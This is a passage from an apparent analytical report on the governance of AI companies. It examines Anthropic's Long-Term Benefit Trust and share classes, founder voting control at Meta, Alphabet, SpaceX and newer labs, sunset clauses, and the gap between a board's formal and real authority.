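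The weak point is the overlap between the two boards, since nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also direct the company that wants to list. If bankers told them that the shares would sell for much more without Class N, they might want to drop it as company directors but would have to refuse as directors of the charity. If they agreed to drop it, an attorney general would have three weeks to prepare a case.

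The safety committee's right of approval has less protection, because it rests on a contract between the Foundation and the company. Their two overlapping boards could amend that contract without California's consent, though they would have to send the state any material amendment promptly and notify it in advance of any material change to the committee's authority.

Issuing new shares would also make it easier for other investors to remove directors. If the Foundation's stake fell to 15%, holders of about 78% of the other shares could reach the two-thirds needed to remove a director, compared with 90% when the restructuring closed. They could still remove only three of the nine directors in a year, and the Foundation would still name the successors, as long as its board had kept the Class N shares.

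## The trust and the share classes at Anthropic

Anthropic built its governance structure in stages. Seven co-founders started the company in 2021, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) received its special stock in 2023, and the company rewrote its share classes for its stock market listing in November 2026. OpenAI's founding choice is easy to identify because its nonprofit came before its investors. Anthropic had outside investors before it had a trust, and had both for about three years before its founders held any extra votes. Whether early choices bind a company like Anthropic depends partly on which date counts as early.

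### How the trust works

The trust has five trustee positions. According to Anthropic (2026), the trustees hold no equity in the company. The trust's main power is to elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors.

The existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus. Each trustee serves a one-year term that can be renewed without limit. If renewals follow the same majority rule, three of the four current trustees could decline to renew a dissenter's term within a year.

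The trustees must tell the board's Nominating and Governance Committee before they appoint anyone. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* points out that Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, which Nasdaq allows because Anthropic is a controlled company. At least one founder therefore learns of a new trustee before the appointment and can argue against it, though the notice gives her no veto.

Anthropic's registration statement says that the trustees should have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October 2026. The fifth seat was vacant when Anthropic listed. None of the four is known mainly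 for work on AI safety, and Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. OpenAI's Foundation now has an alignment researcher among its directors. Such expertise matters if the trustees have to judge whether a technical warning is serious.

*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions, though in most cases it can do so only through the directors it elects. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the registration statement denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a training run, the trustees have to persuade their directors, who must then outvote the rest of the board. If those directors refuse, the trustees can replace them and try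 again.

The trustees also need to know what the company is doing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) is a pseudonymous analysis of the certificate of incorporation in force shortly before the listing. It found that Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. Such a rule would warn the trustees if officers tried to move the model weights to an affiliate. But the rule depends on the officers sending the notice, and it may not cover a chief executive who secretly uses a model inside the company, because nothing has been transferred.

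### How the trust reached a majority

The trust's board seats were to increase from one to three in stages. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an online post about the filed document, quotes a clause under which one stage would follow the board's determination that Anthropic had raised $6 billion. Anthropic easily passed that sum, and one estimate put its total at $13.7 billion by November 2024. But because the clause required the board's determination, directors whom the trust had not chosen had some influence over when its power grew.

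By February 2026 the board had seven seats and the trust had the right to fill four. The trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, in April. Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned in May, and by early October the trust had not replaced him.

That left three directors chosen by the trust (Narasimhan, Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell) and three chosen by shareholders (Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi). Under the certificate then in force, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. For about five months, the trust had the right to elect a majority of the board but had not done so, because it had left a seat empty.

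The trust's four-seat majority may also be less secure than it appears. Zinner notes that one of the trust's seats carries an additional approval requirement. If that approval must come from the founders or managers, the trust can be sure of filling only three seats by itself, one short of a majority.

An earlier version of the certificate also limited the trust by allowing certain matters, listed in a confidential agreement with investors, to require approval from either the director elected by investors or at least 61% of all directors. Even with every seat filled, the trust's directors would have fallen just short of that threshold, with three of five directors (60%) or four of seven (57%). Outsiders could not tell whether dismissing the chief executive was one of these matters. loops found that the clause was gone from the certificate by September 2026, but suspected that the investors'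 agreement still gave their director some powers.

### The five classes of stock

Anthropic's registration statement of October 2026 describes five classes of common stock. Two of them consist of a single share.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
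| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

The general vote covers most matters that come before shareholders, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. With 50.1% of that vote, the founders can fill those three seats even if every other shareholder objects. They have no vote on the four seats that the trust fills.

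The **Class F** share belongs to a limited liability company, the Founder LLC. A majority of the founders who remain in the LLC decide how to vote the share. If they cannot form a majority, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if the founders are deadlocked over a proposal that 60% of the Class A votes favour, 60% of the Class F votes also go in favour and the proposal passes. Public investors therefore decide the general vote when the founders are deadlocked, but rarely otherwise.

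New shares do not dilute Class F. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven founders has about 240 million Class A shares, together roughly a tenth of the company, and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. A founder could give away 98% of that equity and still have a say in the controlling vote. Class F ends only when fewer than three founders have remained in the Founder LLC for 90 days, so five would have to leave. If four left, any two of the remaining three could direct 50.1% of the votes.

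Class T has no expiry date. The trust held 1,000 Class T shares until September 2026, when Anthropic combined them into one. This did not change the trust's power, which comes from the rights of the class.

Anthropic's **Class N** shares keep large business partners from having votes, whereas OpenAI's Class N shares give the Foundation control of the board. After the listing, Amazon owned about 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, and both hold Class N. The Public Benefit Fund, which Anthropic set up to support charities or otherwise advance its mission, received another 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company. Class N shares generally become Class A shares when a holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, but their votes count within Class A's 49.9%, so these sales cannot reduce the founders' majority.

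Companies without votes may still have leverage over Anthropic. Seven technology companies bought $26 billion of Class N stock alongside the public offering, and five of them sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Broadcom supplies equipment, offers financing to help Anthropic pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of the stock. Anthropic has roughly $900 billion of long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Supply contracts determine when it can draw some of its financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner cautions that these contractual rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. But a supplier that objected to a long pause in training could do more about it than an ordinary shareholder.

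Class E is the least familiar part of the structure. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described it as a planned tie-breaker on some corporate issues. According to Popular AI's account of the registration statement, Class E lets employees vote on specified protections. It gives them no general vote and no money, so its importance depends almost entirely on what those protections are.

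### Removing directors, mergers and charter changes

The table applies Delaware's default rules to the voting rights in the registration statement. Anthropic's certificate can require further consents, and some decisions may also need a Class E vote. "The founders" means a majority of those in the Founder LLC.

| Decision | Consents needed | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one of the trust's directors | The trust | The trust |
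| Remove one of the other three directors | A majority of the general vote | The founders |
| Dismiss the chief executive | A majority of the board | The trust's directors, if they fill all four seats and vote together |
| Merge with another company | A majority of the board and of the general vote | The trust's four directors, or the founders |
| Make an ordinary change to the certificate | A majority of the board and of the general vote | The trust's four directors, or the founders |
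| Reduce the trust's right to elect directors | The same two majorities and the trust's class vote | The trust, its four directors, or the founders |

A merger needs the support of both the trust and the founders. If the founders are united behind a merger, public investors cannot stop it, even if every one of them votes against it. The founders cannot force out a chief executive whom the trust's four directors want to keep, because shareholders do not vote on removing the chief executive.

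The trust's empty board seat could allow a merger that cancels the Class T share, because a merger can change a company's certificate without the class vote that an amendment would need. Suppose the founders propose such a merger while the trust has only three directors in office and the chief executive can still break ties. If the board splits three to three, he breaks the tie in favor of the merger, and the Class F share supplies the whole shareholder majority. The merger would then go through unless the certificate gave the trust or the employees a vote on it, or the chief executive's conflict of interest disqualified him from breaking the tie. The trustees could stop such a merger at the board by filling the fourth seat promptly.

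### How the trust can be overridden

A trust that chooses its own members and never expires could go badly wrong, and nobody else could correct it. Anthropic therefore included an override from the start. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority would grow over time. John Morley and his co-authors, who designed the trust as Anthropic's outside counsel, described this "failsafe" on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in 2023.

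Under the certificate in force in 2025, holders of 85% of the voting stock could override the trust. Holders of 75% of the founders' shares, 50% of the first series of preferred stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock could also override it if all three groups agreed. This second route therefore required the support of both the founders and most of the investors.

There is little reason to apply the 85% figure, which still circulates, to the listed company. loops found no override in the certificate as amended in September 2026. That version let the trust's stock become ordinary common stock only with the consent of the trust and supermajorities of several classes. loops inferred that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was unpublished. The five classes in the registration statement include no preferred stock, so the three-group combination could not have survived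 the listing in its old form.

Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. This fits the other accounts of Class E, since an employee vote on "specified protections" would be a natural way to guard the trust from the founders alone. The difficulty of an override depends heavily on the size of the required employee vote, which remains uncertain. A popular chief executive could probably win a bare majority of the Class E votes cast under ordinary circumstances, but if the override needs 80% of all Class E shares, a fifth of the staff could block it by not voting. The precise list of things that the founders and employees can change together is also uncertain.

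Even without those details, the new override differs from the old one in who can start it. Under the 85% rule, outside investors might have been able to remove a trust that cost them money, if the founders held few enough shares. Now that the founders have 50.1% of the general vote, investors can't outvote them. This protects the trust from investors, whom it was designed to resist. But the trust might one day need to restrain the founders, and they hold one of the two keys to the override. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's override, like the one at the imaginary company Northfield, is no use against a trust that has become the founders' ally.

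The employees are the check on the founders' use of this power, but it is hard to know how effective they would be. Many joined Anthropic because of its mission, and they have no financial stake in their Class E shares. But the founders are their employers and colleagues, and few of them have probably met a trustee. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, an employee revolt and pressure from investors helped bring him back within four days, as Stokel-Walker recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). If Anthropic's employees similarly sided with the founders, their votes would make it easier to override the trust.

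A vote of a large workforce offers some protection because it is public and takes time. Suppose the trust's directors learned that the chief executive had used an unreleased model to break into a regulator's email. They could dismiss him at a single meeting if they had four votes. He and his allies would then have to give the staff a reason to overrule the trust.

### The case for the design

According to Morley and his co-authors, Anthropic gave a growing share of the board to people who do not profit from its success because its founders believe AI may soon become immensely powerful. Anthropic says the trust works together with the company's status as a public benefit corporation (PBC).

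Morley wrote that the trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines its pursuit of profit with its mission. This duty is looser than that of OpenAI's directors, who must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. It gives Anthropic's trustees room to accept a commercial risk that some safety researchers would reject.

The phased introduction let investors in 2023 watch the trust choose one director before it chose a majority, and they had the override if it chose badly. In June, Fortune (2026) covered a paper that rated Anthropic's model above OpenAI's but concluded that neither had solved the conflict between mission and money. The key difference the paper identified was the investors' power to terminate the arrangement by supermajority, which Fortune called a "kill switch". By November, investors could no longer command a majority of the general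 vote without the founders, so that power had changed considerably.

The registration statement justifies the founders' new share, Class F, by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Listing on the stock market brought in many shareholders who had never chosen to back a cautious AI company, and without Class F they would have elected three directors and decided every general vote. Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run the company while they hold Class F, and the trust to run it once enough of them have left. That is a reasonable succession plan because people know much more about the current founders' commitment to the mission than about their successors', but it offers less protection if a current founder is the problem.

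### Which criticisms the 2026 filings answered

The best-known early criticism came in 2024 from Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the website AI Lab Watch. His *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the trust's terms or shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked, and that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it. Others worried in particular about Amazon and Google, which owned so much of the company that profit-minded investors seemed able to form a supermajority.

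Stein-Perlman then obtained the certificate of incorporation from Delaware. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reported that the voting thresholds were the only discovery of moderate importance, and that all earlier concerns still stood in some form. Finding nothing worse in the document was only slightly reassuring. Two years later, loops was still asking Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, as well as a voting agreement that might commit the trust to choosing directors in certain ways. On 22 October 2026, four days before the registration statement, Bilanz still called the trust opaque.

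The filings resolved the concern about Amazon and Google by showing that their shares carry no general vote. They also described how trustees are chosen and how long they serve, and stated the trust's right to elect a majority of directors. Because Anthropic is legally liable if the filings mislead investors, they give much stronger assurance of that right than a company blog post would.

The filings largely replaced one worry about the override with another. Stein-Perlman feared that investors would abolish the trust to make more money, and the founders' majority now stands in their way. But Mowshowitz points out that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' help. The 2026 structure should therefore look better than the 2023 one to readers who mainly fear investors, and worse to those who mainly fear insiders.

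No filing could answer Stein-Perlman's last objection. The trust has chosen respected directors, but that does not show it would choose directors the founders opposed, or remove one who had become too close to management. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put the structure under increasing pressure. A serious dispute between the trustees and the founders would be much better evidence of the trust's independence than anything in its documents.

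### The founding moment

The case that Anthropic's creation in 2021 fixed its structure is weak. Most of the formal structure remained open, because a company can give up PBC status fairly easily and the founders had no special votes. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August 2026 that the planned shares would be the first to give Anthropic's leaders extra voting power. The company's creation did bring together the seven people who now control the general vote, and Anthropic traces its work on the trust to the same period.

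In 2023 Anthropic gave the trust Class T stock, which carried the right to elect directors. An amendment removing that right then required either the trust's consent or a supermajority of stockholders. Everyone who invested later bought shares in a company that had already promised the trust a majority of its board. Milton Hershey's transfer of his stock had a similar effect, and it also came years after he founded his company.

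The trust's position also mattered when the founders sought voting control of their own. By September 2026, Anthropic was asking shareholders to approve the plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Delaware law also required the board's approval. If the board voted while the trust's fourth seat was empty, the trust's three directors could have blocked the plan by voting together, because Dario Amodei stood to gain from it and should not have been able to break the tie. They evidently let it through, and the trust kept its four seats. The vote probably gave the trust the best bargaining position it will have for years.

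Lock-in is better dated to 2023 if the question is who chooses most of the board, and to 2026 if it is who can overrule the trust. Without the 2023 transfer, the founders' 50.1% would probably elect all seven directors, and Anthropic would look much like Meta. Without the 2026 share, public investors would elect three directors, and the founders would need those investors' support to change anything. For someone worried about misuse by the founders, 2026 matters at least as much as 2023, although by then the company was five years old and worth more than a trillion dollars.

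When Class F ends, on a date Anthropic has not set, Class A holders will elect the three directors whom the founders now choose. KSL reports that the board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. If someone who does not share the mission ever acquires the Class T stock, directors will still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. That duty leaves them a great deal of discretion, and by then the directors may be people whom neither the founders nor the trust chose.

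## Founder voting control

Anthropic's founders share control with a trust that they cannot abolish by themselves. Founders with multi-class stock at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX do not share control with such a trust, and they could sell much of their stock before losing control.

### How small a stake is enough

Suppose a founder owns a fraction *s* of a company's shares, each with *k* votes, while everyone else's shares have one vote each. The founder has a majority of the votes when *ks* is greater than 1 − *s*, or equivalently when *s* is greater than 1/(*k* + 1). With one vote per share, the founder needs more than half the shares. With ten votes per share, anything above about 9.1% is enough, and with twenty, anything above about 4.8%.

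Nonvoting stock lowers the threshold further. If a fraction *n* of all the shares has no votes, the founder needs more than (1 − *n*)/(*k* + 1) of the total. If half the shares are nonvoting, for example, a founder with ten-vote shares needs only about 4.5% of the company. A company can also pay its staff in nonvoting shares without weakening its founders' voting control. Alphabet pays its directors and senior executives in Class C stock, which has no votes. SpaceX has also authorised nonvoting Class C stock, but had issued none when it listed.

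Founders whose shares carry extra votes still lose voting power when the company sells voting stock. The table follows a founder who owns 20 of a company's first 100 shares. The founder's shares carry ten votes each, and the company sells one-vote shares to investors. The last column shows the voting power of a single share that carries a fixed percentage of the vote, like Anthropic's Class F.

| Total shares | Founder's stake | Votes from ten-vote shares | Votes from a fixed share |
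|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 71.4% | 50.1% |
| 200 | 10% | 52.6% | 50.1% |
| 300 | 6.7% | 41.7% | 50.1% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 16.9% | 50.1% |

The founder with ten-vote shares loses the majority when the total reaches 220. A founder with a fixed share of the votes never has to choose between raising money and keeping control, a considerable advantage in a business that needs as much capital as frontier AI. The data company Palantir used a similar arrangement when it listed in 2020. Its three founders' special shares adjust to give them just under half the votes, but only while they keep a minimum number of shares.

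### Control at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

| Company | Founder's share of the stock | Founder's share of the votes | Power over the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (April 2026) | Mark Zuckerberg, 13.5% | 60.8% | Can elect every director |
| Alphabet (April 2026) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, under 11% together | 52.7% together | Can elect every director if they agree |
| SpaceX (October 2026) | Elon Musk, about 45% | About 86% | Can elect every director, and a majority through Class B alone |

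**Meta.** Zuckerberg has 99.8% of the ten-vote Class B shares, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). If the shares he sold became ordinary one-vote stock, he could sell almost a third of his holding and still have a majority of the votes. Meta classes eleven of its twelve directors as independent, but Zuckerberg can replace any of them.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has been a director of Facebook, now Meta, since 2008. In 2016 he served on a board committee that negotiated with Mark Zuckerberg over a plan to issue nonvoting shares, which would have let Zuckerberg give away most of his stock and keep control. Outside shareholders, who did not have enough votes to block the plan, sued. They alleged in court filings that Andreessen had secretly coached Zuckerberg by text message during the talks. The company dropped the plan in 2017, shortly before Zuckerberg was due to testify.

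At Alphabet, Page has 27.4% of the votes and Brin has 25.3%, so they have a majority together but neither controls the company alone. If they disagreed, Page would need slightly under half of the remaining votes to win, and Brin slightly over half. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, has less than 1% of the votes, so the founders could have the board dismiss him if he misused Google DeepMind's models. DeepMind's leaders also answer to Alphabet's board, because DeepMind once sought more independence from Google and did not get it.

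**SpaceX.** SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) put Musk's share of the vote at 84.3% before the June listing and about 83.6% after it. By October there were fewer Class B shares, according to the company's quarterly report, which would have raised his share of the vote to about 86% if he still held all the shares listed for him in the prospectus. His stake in the profits may be less than the 45% in the table, because some of his shares may depend on milestones that SpaceX has yet to meet.

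Musk's control of the board depends much less on the size of his stake than Zuckerberg's does, because Class B elects a majority of SpaceX's directors no matter how few Class B shares remain. According to the October figures, other people held about 115 million Class B shares. Musk could therefore sell 98% of his stock, keep less than 1% of the company, and still choose most of the board. He would also keep his veto over his own dismissal, a provision that Lucian Bebchuk has called "not common", according to the Miami Herald.

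SpaceX is considering combining with Tesla, the carmaker that Musk also runs, but had not announced an agreement when it filed its October report. Paying Tesla's shareholders in Class A stock could dilute Musk's share of the general vote but would not affect his right to elect most of the board.

### Suing a founder who cannot be outvoted

SpaceX has also made it harder for shareholders to sue. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer to Implement the SEC's New* (2026) describes bylaws that send most disputes with the company, its directors or Musk to private arbitration. Shareholders also give up jury trials and class actions, which let many people with small losses sue together. Without class actions, few investors would find a claim worth pursuing, because a lawsuit can cost far more than one person lost.

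Shareholders can still bring a derivative suit, which is a suit on the company's behalf, usually over harm done by a director or controller. But SpaceX requires them to hold 3% of its stock to do so, the highest threshold Texas allows. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* values that stake at roughly $37 billion, based on a company valuation of $1.25 trillion. At the listing price of $135 a share, it is worth about $55 billion. Very few investors own that much of any company, and those who do often want to stay on good terms with its management.

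Delaware, where Meta and Alphabet are incorporated, has no such minimum for derivative suits. In July 2025, on the second day of trial, Zuckerberg and other current and former Meta directors settled a derivative suit over the company's handling of users' privacy. Such suits can recover money and force directors to testify, but they rarely remove a founder.

Public pension officials from New York and California objected to SpaceX's terms before the listing. The Texas Lawbook says their complaints included the permanent extra votes, the arbitration rule and Musk's several jobs. The National Law Review adds that MSCI, which rates companies for investors, gave SpaceX its lowest rating for environmental, social and governance matters. SpaceX raised $75 billion anyway, so investors seem unlikely to make other founders accept stricter terms.

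### xAI's public benefit status

Musk founded xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's equivalent of a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up that status by May 2024 without announcing it. xAI did not regain the status when it merged with Musk's social network X in March 2025, and it now belongs to SpaceX, an ordinary Texas corporation.

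xAI dropped the status in the same year that Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could stop OpenAI's nonprofit from giving up control because its assets belonged to a charity. xAI had no charitable assets, and Musk controlled it, so no one with a veto had a reason to resist. The change itself may have cost the public little, since the duty to balance interests is weak and only shareholders can usually enforce it. But it is a good example of how easily a controlling founder can undo a commitment made at founding when no one else's consent is needed.

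### Newer laboratories

Some newer companies have given founders even more formal power. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. That year, The Information reported that the founding team's shares carried 100 votes each and that the other founders had let Murati vote theirs. With 100 votes per share, just under 1% of the shares is enough for a majority of the votes.

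Murati also reportedly has one more vote on the board than all the other directors combined. If there are five others with one vote each, she has six. This gives her more control than Zuckerberg has at Meta, where the directors could dismiss him before he replaced them. Murati could outvote the other directors even if they all wanted to remove her. Her voting control did not prevent several co-founders from leaving for Meta and OpenAI within a year.

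Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, has not published its share classes or voting rules. CNBC reported that in 2025 Sutskever turned down an offer from Meta to buy the company. That suggests he has a good deal of influence, but he might have persuaded his investors without having more votes than they did.

### The case against permanent control

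In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), Bebchuk and the law professor Kobi Kastiel accept that a founder's control may benefit investors when a company goes public. They object to control with no end date, because its benefits tend to shrink over time and its costs tend to grow.

The benefits of founder control shrink because the founder's skill matters less over time. Someone who was the best person to run a company at 28 may not be at 60, after the technology has changed several times. Bebchuk and Kastiel point to Sumner Redstone, who controlled the media companies Viacom and CBS in his nineties while people close to him fought in court over his mental capacity.

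The costs of founder control grow because founders usually sell shares or give them away. Suppose a project would cost a company $10 billion and give its founder prestige and influence worth $2 billion to him. If he owned 40% of the stock, he would bear $4 billion of the cost and refuse, but with 10% he would bear only $1 billion and might go ahead. The founder also has less financial reason to give up control as his stake falls, as with the controller in Bebchuk and Roe's model. Bebchuk and Kastiel therefore don't expect founders to end these arrangements voluntarily, even when ending them would make the company more valuable.

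Defenders of founder control reply that public investors are too impatient, and Meta's board says the company's share structure lets directors and managers focus on the long term. Reality Labs, Meta's virtual-reality and hardware division, accounted for 18% of the company's costs in 2025, or about $21 billion. Ordinary shareholders might well have forced Meta to cut that spending. The division's products may not succeed for another decade, so neither side can yet use Reality Labs to show whether a cut would have been right.

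Most outside shareholders at Meta and Alphabet support equal voting. In a statement published by PRI, an investor network, supporters of equal voting at Meta say that 84% of outside shareholders backed their proposal in 2024. Outside shareholders have only about 39% of the votes, so that was roughly a third of the total. Barchart's *Meta Platforms Investors Reject Proposals as Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI* reports that a similar proposal failed in May 2026, along with the other outside proposals. Meta's board also opposed a proposal to publish results separately for each share class, which would have shown exactly how outside investors voted. At Alphabet's meeting in June, equal voting got about 31% of the votes, or an estimated 96% excluding insiders.

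### What happens to company value

*The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018) tested the life-cycle argument by comparing the market values of companies with two classes of stock and similar companies with one, from listing onwards. The companies with two classes were worth more at first, on average. Their advantage faded over roughly six to nine years and then tended to become a disadvantage, while the gap between the controllers' votes and their economic stakes widened.

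This pattern fits Bebchuk and Kastiel's account but does not show that extra votes caused the early advantage or the later decline. Founders of the most promising companies can demand extra votes, so these companies might have started with high valuations under any voting rules. If early excitement inflated those valuations, they would also tend to fall later.

Jay Ritter's figures, as reported by Lichtenberg, look more favourable to founders. Among technology companies that have listed since 1980, shares in those with more than one class returned about 19 percentage points more than similar stocks in the three years after listing, while shares in those with a single class returned 2.4 points less. This is compatible with the results of Cremers and his co-authors, because three years is well within the period in which they found an advantage. Ritter's figures are weak evidence for control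 that lasts thirty years, because they cover a short period and measure shareholders' returns, which depend on the starting price.

### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a founder's extra votes without requiring the founder's consent when it takes effect. A **time-based sunset** does this on a fixed date. The online marketplace Groupon listed in 2011 with founder shares that carried 150 votes each and became ordinary shares five years later. Bebchuk and Kastiel suggest a limit of perhaps ten or fifteen years, which shareholders unaffiliated with the founder could vote to extend. The PRI proposal at Meta was for a phase-out within seven years, or another period that the board could justify.

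An **event-based sunset** takes effect when a particular event occurs, such as the founder's death, departure from the company or sale of most of his or her shares. Anthropic's Class F ends when too few founders remain in the company that holds it. Facebook's plan to issue nonvoting stock, which it abandoned in 2017, would also have ended Zuckerberg's majority control if he had left the company's leadership.

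The law professors Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon prefer event-based clauses in *The Problem of Sunsets* (2019). They argue that when a company lists, nobody can know how long its founder's control will be useful, and that a fixed date may arrive in the middle of an important project. A founder who expects to lose power on that date may also sell the company early or rush to finish a risky plan. But the founder often controls the event that triggers an event-based clause. If his extra votes end when he retires, he has a strong reason to stay on.

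In 2018, Robert Jackson, then a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, compared companies whose founders had permanent extra votes with companies whose founders' extra votes were set to expire under a sunset provision. Among companies listed for at least seven years, those with permanent extra votes were worth substantially less. But founders who accept a sunset may differ from those who refuse one, and those differences may explain some of the gap.

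If a founder's extra votes expire only after ten or fifteen years, that may be too late for an AI company, which could build several generations of far more powerful models before then. The events that usually end those votes earlier do not include insider misuse. A certificate of incorporation could end them if a court found that the founder had used the company's models to break the law, but a ruling would take years and depend on evidence the founder might control. A faster trigger, such as a finding by an outside safety body, would require the founder to trust that body with his position. The company would have to adopt any trigger before the founder had enough votes to refuse it.

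### Losing investors as a check

Voting control prevents investors from removing a founder, whether the founder spends too much on safety or misuses AI. Suppose Meta's directors learned that Zuckerberg had used an unreleased model to read a regulator's email. They could dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then elect new directors who would reinstate him. SpaceX's directors could not even dismiss Musk as chief executive.

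How much founder voting control weakens oversight depends on what other investors would have done with their votes. They seldom know how executives use unreleased models, and some would tolerate misconduct that raised profits. But a public scandal can change their minds quickly, and at a company with dispersed owners, directors who ignored it would risk losing their seats. Founder control removes that risk, even when a scandal has given outside investors the evidence to act.

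Investors can still sell their shares, which lowers the price but leaves the founder in charge. They can also refuse to provide new money, but that puts little pressure on Meta, which made $83 billion from its operations in 2025 and can pay for a great deal of AI itself. SpaceX depends more on outside funding. In the first three months of 2026, it spent about $16 billion more on investments than its operations brought in. At that rate, the $51 billion in cash it held at the end of September would last less than a year.

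## Formal authority and real authority

A board can have the legal right to dismiss a chief executive but lack the power to make the dismissal last. In November 2023, OpenAI had no controlling founder, and no shareholders could vote out its board. The board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on a Friday. By the following Tuesday night he had the job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were giving up their seats.

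### Why the right to decide is not control

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the legal right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. It explains the gap between the two by what each side knows, and its examples include a board and its management.

Suppose a board must choose one of several projects, or none. The projects look alike at first, but at least one would be very bad for the board's aims, and at least one would be very bad for the chief executive. With some effort, the board has a probability *E* of learning what every project would bring, and the chief executive has a probability *e*. An informed board picks the project it likes best, whatever the chief executive recommends. If only the chief executive is informed, he recommends his own favourite. The board approves it, because it expects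 to gain something from his choice and might do far worse by choosing blindly. If neither is informed, they choose none.

The chief executive therefore decides, in effect, with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. A part-time board might have an *E* of 0.1, and a full-time chief executive an *e* of 0.9. The table shows this case and one in which the board raises *E*, its chance of being informed, to 0.5.

| | Board is informed and decides | Only the chief executive is informed, and in effect decides | Neither is informed |
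|---|---|---|---|
| *E* = 0.1, *e* = 0.9 | 10% | 81% | 9% |
| *E* = 0.5, *e* = 0.9 | 50% | 45% | 5% |

The board's ignorance matters only when the two sides want different things. If they would favour the same project 60% of the time and *E* is 0.1, then in about 32% of cases the company does something that an informed board would have rejected. That figure falls to 18% when *E* is 0.5.

These figures assume that the chief executive works equally hard in both cases. Aghion and Tirole expect him to work less hard under a well-informed board, because it is more likely to overrule him. This is a serious argument for leaving a chief executive alone on product decisions, but it does not extend to misconduct. Everyone usually knows in advance that insider misuse is wrong, and Aghion and Tirole accept that closer checking makes people behave better in such cases, as with embezzlement.

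Several things keep *E* low. Directors with many other duties have little time for each decision, and urgent decisions leave them even less. When several people share the benefit of checking, each may leave it to the others. The chief executive may also prefer a board that knows little. In the model, he helps the board investigate only if he expects its favourite project to bring him more than a fraction *e* of what his own favourite would. With *e* at 0.9, even a mild disagreement can be enough to keep him quiet.

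Most boards let the chief executive act without approving each decision in advance, and intervene afterwards if they must. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation. Intervening harms the company too, so a board does it only to prevent a greater harm. If overruling the chief executive would do 10 units of harm, the board tolerates any decision that does less than 10. If the staff would leave with him, overruling him might do 50 units of harm, and the board would then tolerate much more harmful decisions, although its legal powers are the same.

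### What OpenAI's directors knew

OpenAI's board learned about the November 2022 launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, according to depositions by two directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. GeekWire reported their testimony after examining more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. McCauley found it extremely concerning that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge. Toner was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. Altman answered that the directors had been discussing a chat product for months and that ChatGPT was a research preview of existing technology. He acknowledged that he had probably not emailed them about the release.

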